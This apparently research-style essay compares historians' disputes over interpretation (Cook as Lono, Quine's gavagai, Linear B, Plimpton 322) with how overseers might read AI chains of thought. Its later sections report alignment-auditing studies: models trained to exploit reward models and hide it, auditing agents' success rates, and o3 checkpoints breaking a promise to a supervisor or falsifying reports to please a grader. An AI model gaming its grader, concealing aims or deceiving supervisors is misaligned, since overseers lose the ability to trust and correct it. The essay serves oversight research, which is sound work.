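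Cook's ships anchored in Kealakekua Bay, on the island of Hawaii, in January 1779. Priests wrapped Cook in red cloth, crowds lay face down as he passed, and people called him Lono, the name of a fertility god. He left in early February, returned a week later with a broken mast, and died in a fight on the shore after trying to take the king hostage over a stolen boat.

Sahlins held that the Hawaiians took Cook for the god Lono himself. Cook had arrived during the Makahiki, Lono's yearly festival, when priests carried the god's image around the island. According to Times Higher Education's summary of the argument, his ships happened to approach along the path the god was supposed to take. Lono's departure ended the festival, so when Cook returned a week after leaving, Sahlins argued, the Hawaiians saw him as a god out of place and a threat to the king.

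Obeyesekere replied in *The Apotheosis of Captain Cook* (1992) that the story was a European myth. In his view the ceremonies made Cook a chief, and if Hawaiians ever turned him into a god, they did so after his death and for political reasons.

The two men also disagreed about the witnesses. Cook's officers and sailors kept many journals, but they knew little Hawaiian. David Malo and other Hawaiian writers knew the language and customs, but they described the Makahiki decades later, after they had become Christians, and Obeyesekere suspected missionary influence. In *Captain Cook at Hawaii* (1989), Sahlins had already answered some Danish scholars who thought that the journals contradicted Malo and that Sahlins had accepted Malo uncritically. In *How "Natives" Think* (1996), he complained that Obeyesekere kept changing his claim about the journals, sometimes saying that nobody on the ships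 could have learned from the Hawaiians that Cook was Lono, and sometimes that only the major journal keepers hadn't thought so.

Each man accused the other of imposing Western ideas. Obeyesekere thought the story flattered white people and denied the Hawaiians ordinary good sense. Sahlins answered that turning them into calculating politicians was the real imperialism, because it left no room for a Hawaiian way of thinking. Lukes (2012), in *Different cultures, different rationalities?*, connects the quarrel with Winch's argument about the Azande. Sahlins believed that different cultures have different rationalities, while Obeyesekere believed they all share a "practical rationality". Both accusations might be fair, but neither is evidence of what Hawaiians thought in 1779.

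In *Aloha, aloha*, a review of Sahlins's book, the philosopher Ian Hacking admits that he began with a bias towards Obeyesekere but came to think Sahlins was probably right. The timing seems the most useful evidence, since Sahlins can explain why a warm welcome turned hostile once the festival was over. But the Hawaiians may have been tired of feeding two crews, and Cook's attempt to seize their king is enough to explain the fight. Seeing how they received a second captain at another time of year would have helped to separate these explanations, but historians can't run that experiment.

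### Quine's rabbits

W. V. Quine thought that even unlimited evidence of behaviour would not settle some disputes about meaning. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. He argued that the word could mean "rabbit" or "attached part of a rabbit", because whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one.

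The linguist could ask whether this *gavagai* is the same as that one, but first he has to translate the local expression for "is the same as". If he decides it means "belongs to the same rabbit as", the answers will fit "rabbit part" just as well. Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say or do and still be incompatible with each other.

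The British philosopher Gareth Evans replied in 1975 that the way words combine narrows the choice of translations. Suppose people refuse to call a brown rabbit with one white foot a "white *gavagai*". If *gavagai* meant "rabbit part", the foot would qualify, so they seem to be talking about whole rabbits. A defender of Quine can change the translation of "white" as well, but each such change makes the translation manual more contrived.

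Quine didn't think that linguists should stop translating, and his rabbit example gives overseers little reason to worry. If two translation manuals lead to the same predictions about everything a model will ever do, they will also lead to the same warnings. The dispute about Cook is different, because Sahlins and Obeyesekere could have predicted different welcomes for that second captain. The available evidence didn't settle their dispute, but more could have helped. Quine's argument still shows that more than one reading can correctly predict everything observed so far.

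### The tripod tablet

Sometimes the missing evidence turns up. Linear B is a script on clay tablets from Bronze Age Crete and mainland Greece. The English architect Michael Ventris sorted its signs into a grid by which ones seemed to share a consonant or a vowel. He then guessed that certain words were Cretan place names, such as Knossos, and used them to fill in the sounds. In 1952 the results began to look like Greek, which surprised him because he had expected a relative of Etruscan.

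Sceptics reasonably objected that Ventris's spelling rules were so loose that a determined reader might find Greek almost anywhere. On his account, scribes left out many consonants at the ends of syllables and used the same signs for *l* and *r*.

In 1953 Carl Blegen, who was excavating the palace at Pylos, tried Ventris's sound values on a tablet that his team had dug up the year before and only recently cleaned. Next to a drawing on it of a three-legged cauldron and the number 2, the signs spelled *ti-ri-po-de*, which is Greek for two tripods. Other drawings showed jars with four handles, three handles and none, and the words beside them read *qe-to-ro-we*, *ti-ri-o-we* and *a-no-we*, or "four-eared", "three-eared" and "earless".

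This was a strong test because Ventris had settled the values before anyone could read the tablet, and because anyone can count the handles without knowing Greek. Randomly matching three handle words to three kinds of jar would succeed one time in six, so the matching alone is weak evidence. Wrong values would be much less likely to produce Greek words for numbers of handles at all. A few scholars, notably A. J. Beattie in Edinburgh, rejected the decipherment for years, but most accepted it.

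The pictures confirmed the sounds and the language, but not everything historians want to know. For example, the tablets mention a *wa-na-ka*, Homer's word for a lord, but historians still have to work out from other evidence what such a person did. An overseer could run a similar test by writing a glossary of a model's odd words and then, without changing it, using it to read new chains of thought whose subject he can check independently, for instance in a log of which files the model opened.

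### Robson's six criteria

Most historians never get new evidence like the tripod tablet to test a reading against, so they have to rank rival readings of the evidence they already have. Plimpton 322 is a broken clay tablet from the Babylonian city of Larsa, dating from the eighteenth century BCE. Its fifteen rows list the short side and the diagonal of right-angled triangles whose sides are all whole numbers. In the first row these are 119 and 169, so the long side is 120.

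The usual explanation was that the scribe picked pairs of whole numbers, $p$ and $q$, and calculated $p^2-q^2$ for the short side and $p^2+q^2$ for the diagonal. With 12 and 5, this gives 119 and 169. Others thought the tablet was a trigonometric table. Robson (2001), in *Neither Sherlock Holmes nor Babylon*, complained that mathematicians had treated the tablet like a detective story whose clues were all in its numbers. She set out six criteria for judging any explanation and applied them to the $p$ and $q$ explanation.

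| Criterion | What an explanation must do | How the $p$ and $q$ explanation fares |
|---|---|---|
| Historical sensitivity | Avoid concepts foreign to the period | Needs a scribe who thought about odd numbers and common divisors |
| Cultural consistency | Fit the rest of Old Babylonian mathematics | Has little support from other tablets |
| Calculational plausibility | Account for the numbers and the mistakes by known techniques | Explains one mistake only as a string of blunders |
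| Physical reality | Restore the missing part to a tablet of plausible size | Doesn't address this |
| Textual completeness | Explain the headings as well as the numbers | Can't explain the first surviving heading |
| Tabular order | Follow the scribes' practice of working from left to right and sorting rows by the first column | Would put unsorted columns first |

The explanation also leaves the scribe with too many choices. Almost all the values of $p$ and $q$ come from the standard tables of reciprocals. Those tables and one extra value give 44 different numbers, which make 946 pairs. Even a scribe who knew how to discard the unsuitable pairs would have had 159 left, and the theory doesn't explain how he found the right fifteen.

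The trigonometric reading does badly on the first two criteria. Robson argues that it needs an idea of angle that the scribes did not have. They thought of a circle as the figure inside a circumference, whereas we think of it as formed by a radius turning about a centre. For example, one scribe who already knew a log's diameter tripled it to get the circumference, squared the circumference, and took a twelfth of the result as the area.

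Robson prefers an explanation that starts from a number $x$ and its reciprocal, which scribes used together in other problems, including the one on YBC 6967. It relies on the fact that

$$\left(\frac{x+1/x}{2}\right)^2-\left(\frac{x-1/x}{2}\right)^2=1$$

Half the sum and half the difference of $x$ and $1/x$ are therefore the diagonal and short side of a triangle whose long side is 1. If $x$ is 2.4, they are about 1.4083 and 0.9917, and multiplying both by 120 gives 169 and 119. Since $x$ equals $p/q$, both procedures produce the same triangles, and historians can tell them apart only by the headings, the order of the columns and the mistakes. In row 13, for example, the scribe wrote 25,921 instead of its square root, 161, so he probably had the square in his working.

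Robson wrote the criteria herself and favours an explanation that does well by them, so they are not an impartial test. But readers can see each criterion and dispute it separately, and most of the criteria rest on evidence from outside the tablet. For instance, the rule about the order of columns and rows holds for all fifteen other tabular calculations she cites. Before choosing between two readings of "aggregator", an overseer could likewise write down that the right one must fit every occurrence of the word and explain the model's mistakes.

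### Experiments on the thinker

Overseers can often do better than historians, because they can run the model again on the same task and measure how often it behaves in a particular way. If the model breaks a rule in about half of the runs, 25 runs give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and 300 runs reduce it to about 6.

They can also remove or replace a single word, or alter the model's activations, while leaving everything else unchanged. They can train a model to have a secret, then test whether people who weren't told the secret can discover it. To run an equivalent test, Robson would have had to teach a scribe a method for calculating a table, then ask her colleagues to work out the method.

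### Auditing games

Researchers at Anthropic played such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, even by exploiting flaws in those programs. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model not to admit what it was doing.

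Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. This suggests that access matters a great deal, although four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences between the teams.

A team can play the game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but AI investigators can start afresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues report that an AI agent solved the same game in 13% of attempts and tended to get stuck on its early guesses. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. At a 13% success rate, just four independent attempts would include at least one success 43% of the time, so the pooled agents probably shared some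 mistakes or failed to recognise the right answer when one of them found it.

In a larger successor, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in versions of the open model Llama 3.3. They taught each behaviour through either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, then used a milder or a stronger method to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

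| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that wrote many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that got the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplied the opening words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

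Getting a model to write the user's side of a conversation helped uncover a bias in one that gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. The users it invented kept claiming to work at Anthropic, so the agent investigating the model compared how it treated people from different companies.

The attempt to make models more honest backfired, because they often confessed to faults they didn't have and agents investigated those. False confessions from frightened suspects misled inquisitors in the same way. The transcripts from Petri led agents to look for self-preservation, which they seldom considered otherwise. Even good evidence didn't always lead agents to the right answer. One model became increasingly peppy as a conversation went on, and agents mistook this for sycophancy even though the summaries described it directly.

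The agents' success also depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing, and 22.2% of the time with models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. Nobody knows which of these a commercial model with a real hidden aim would resemble.

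Every model in the benchmark had something hidden, so the success rates don't measure how often an agent would wrongly flag a model with nothing hidden. A game from Anthropic did include such models, where a human auditor working with an AI agent had to identify the three saboteurs among five models.

The planted behaviours also had ordinary English names. Researchers could bring the game closer to an overseer's problem by planting a shifted meaning, for example by training a model to use "harbour" for any step it will later undo. Historians and engineers could then read the same transcripts, and scoring both groups would provide the missing evidence on whether training in the humanities helps.

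### Two beliefs about the grader

An experiment can also separate two interpretations when nobody knows beforehand which is right. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend will behave exactly like one whose goal is to satisfy its grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs.

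They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and the company's leaders prefer another. They trained the other copy on documents with the preferences swapped. None of the documents described how an AI behaves, so the copies had no AI behavior to imitate. Let $R_1$ be how often a model uses a style when it believes that the grader prefers it and the leaders don't, and $R_2$ how often it uses the same style when it believes the reverse. If $R_1-R_2$ is positive, the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the leaders'.

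Højmark and colleagues first tried documents about only one party's wishes, and the results were useless. A model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leaders would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. They also avoided stating the grader's wishes in the prompt, because a model may recognise such a statement as a test.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to how that model was trained, which may be right, but the method needs more checking if the result for one of three test models has to be explained away.

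They then applied the method to checkpoints of o3 from before its safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needs that tool to finish the job.

| What the model had learned to believe | Early checkpoint broke its promise | Late checkpoint broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leaders want honesty | 40% | 87% |
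| The grader rewards honesty, and leaders want the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's gap of 78 percentage points is too large to be due to chance, since each figure is based on about 300 runs. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave a similar result. The pattern is hard to reconcile with a model that simply follows its developers' wishes, because in both conditions the late checkpoint did nearly the opposite of what it believed the leaders wanted.

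Even this experiment does not show whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to cover both. To tell these apart, a further experiment would have to vary what the model believes approval will lead to.

The documents may also have changed more than the beliefs they were about. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often, perhaps because they kept mentioning honesty. The evidence of a trend also comes from only one training run.

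The method also depends on translation, because it works only if the model connects the "grader" in the documents with whatever it means by "watchers" or "aggregator". Højmark and colleagues worry that further reinforcement learning could give models concepts that ordinary documents can't express well. The large effect they found suggests that the match was good enough for o3. If another model showed no effect, they couldn't tell whether it was indifferent to its grader or had failed to connect the documents with its own concept.

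### Models that have read only old books

Interpreters could practise on language models trained only on old texts. The outlook of such a model is unfamiliar, but historians know a good deal about its period, and researchers can search all its training text. Developers had built quite a few of these models by the end of 2026. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained talkie, the largest of those discussed below, on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, then asked several of these models about historical events (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026).

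| Model | Parameters | Last year of its texts | Events before that year described and dated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 6.2% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 5.6% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0% |

Others include Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) built much smaller models from 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. He checked the time limit by measuring how improbable different words were under the models. With his largest model, words from after 1918 scored about 3.1 bits per byte higher than words from the period, which makes each letter roughly eight or nine times less probable. Modern Polish models showed no such gap.

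Keeping later knowledge out of a model is hard. An early version of talkie contained facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one contains facts about the division of Germany after the Second World War. Information about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 got into TypewriterLM through a late volume of a series that began before 1913, because the library's records gave only the date of the first volume.

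Removing everything that looks modern is also a mistake, because old texts can contain apparent anachronisms. Kocur found "Stalin" as an ordinary surname in the Polish press of 1914, a comic story from 1905 set in 1953, and an encyclopedia in which scanning software had misread 1289 as 1989. An overseer who searches chains of thought for suspicious words will get similar false alarms.

For practice, someone could read a few hundred of talkie's answers, write down what they think a word such as "race" or "nerves" means in them, and predict how talkie will use the word in new answers. Running the model and comparing its answers with the predictions would show whether they had understood the word as talkie uses it. Searching the training texts would show whether talkie's usage matches that of its period, which is a separate question because talkie gets most historical events wrong. I know of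 no study that uses these models to train or score interpreters.

The practice would be easier than the real task in one respect, because books from 1913 were written for readers and a chain of thought mostly isn't. Researchers could make it harder by training an old-text model with reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems and rewarding only its final answers. Any drift in the model's language would then start from the language of texts they could search in full.

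Modern AI can also introduce modern habits into the material. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers during training, which left an earlier version answering in listicles. Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by building every training answer from the words of a historical passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

### The cost of reading

Careful reading takes a long time. An expert who spent half an hour on each of the roughly 1,300 chains of thought that METR went through after the Hugging Face incident would need 650 hours, or about four months of full-time work. Højmark and colleagues' main experiment on coding style produced some 600,000 samples, which would take one person about five years of full-time work to read at one a minute. They didn't have to read them all because a program could count the quotation marks, but someone has to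 notice a shift in meaning before a program can count it.

AI readers can handle the volume, but they may make the same mistakes as one another. Luo and colleagues used one of Google's Gemini models both to choose the questions about historical events and to mark the answers, and they acknowledge that this favours events a modern model knows about. Two AI readers trained on much the same text might both misread "scoreboard" as the score in a game. A reader from the same family as the model it reads may not understand it correctly either, since some of Sullivan and Koller's sibling runs followed each other poorly.

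Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use their old-text models as judges, so that modern expectations don't influence the judgments. Overseers could similarly combine AI readers with different training, even if some are weaker. Two readers that each miss 20% of the important passages will together miss only 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 20% if they miss the same passages. Overseers can measure how much the mistakes overlap by planting passages whose meaning they know and counting how many both readers miss.

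Experts would then read the transcripts that the AI readers flag, along with a random sample of the rest. Suppose an AI reader flags 500 transcripts out of 100,000, and an expert reads 300 of the others and finds nothing wrong. The true rate of missed cases could still be as high as 1%, or nearly 1,000 transcripts. Reading 3,000 would lower that limit to about 100, but it would take ten times as much reading, and the expert could still be making the same mistake as the AI reader. Some of the planted passages should therefore go into the expert's sample too.
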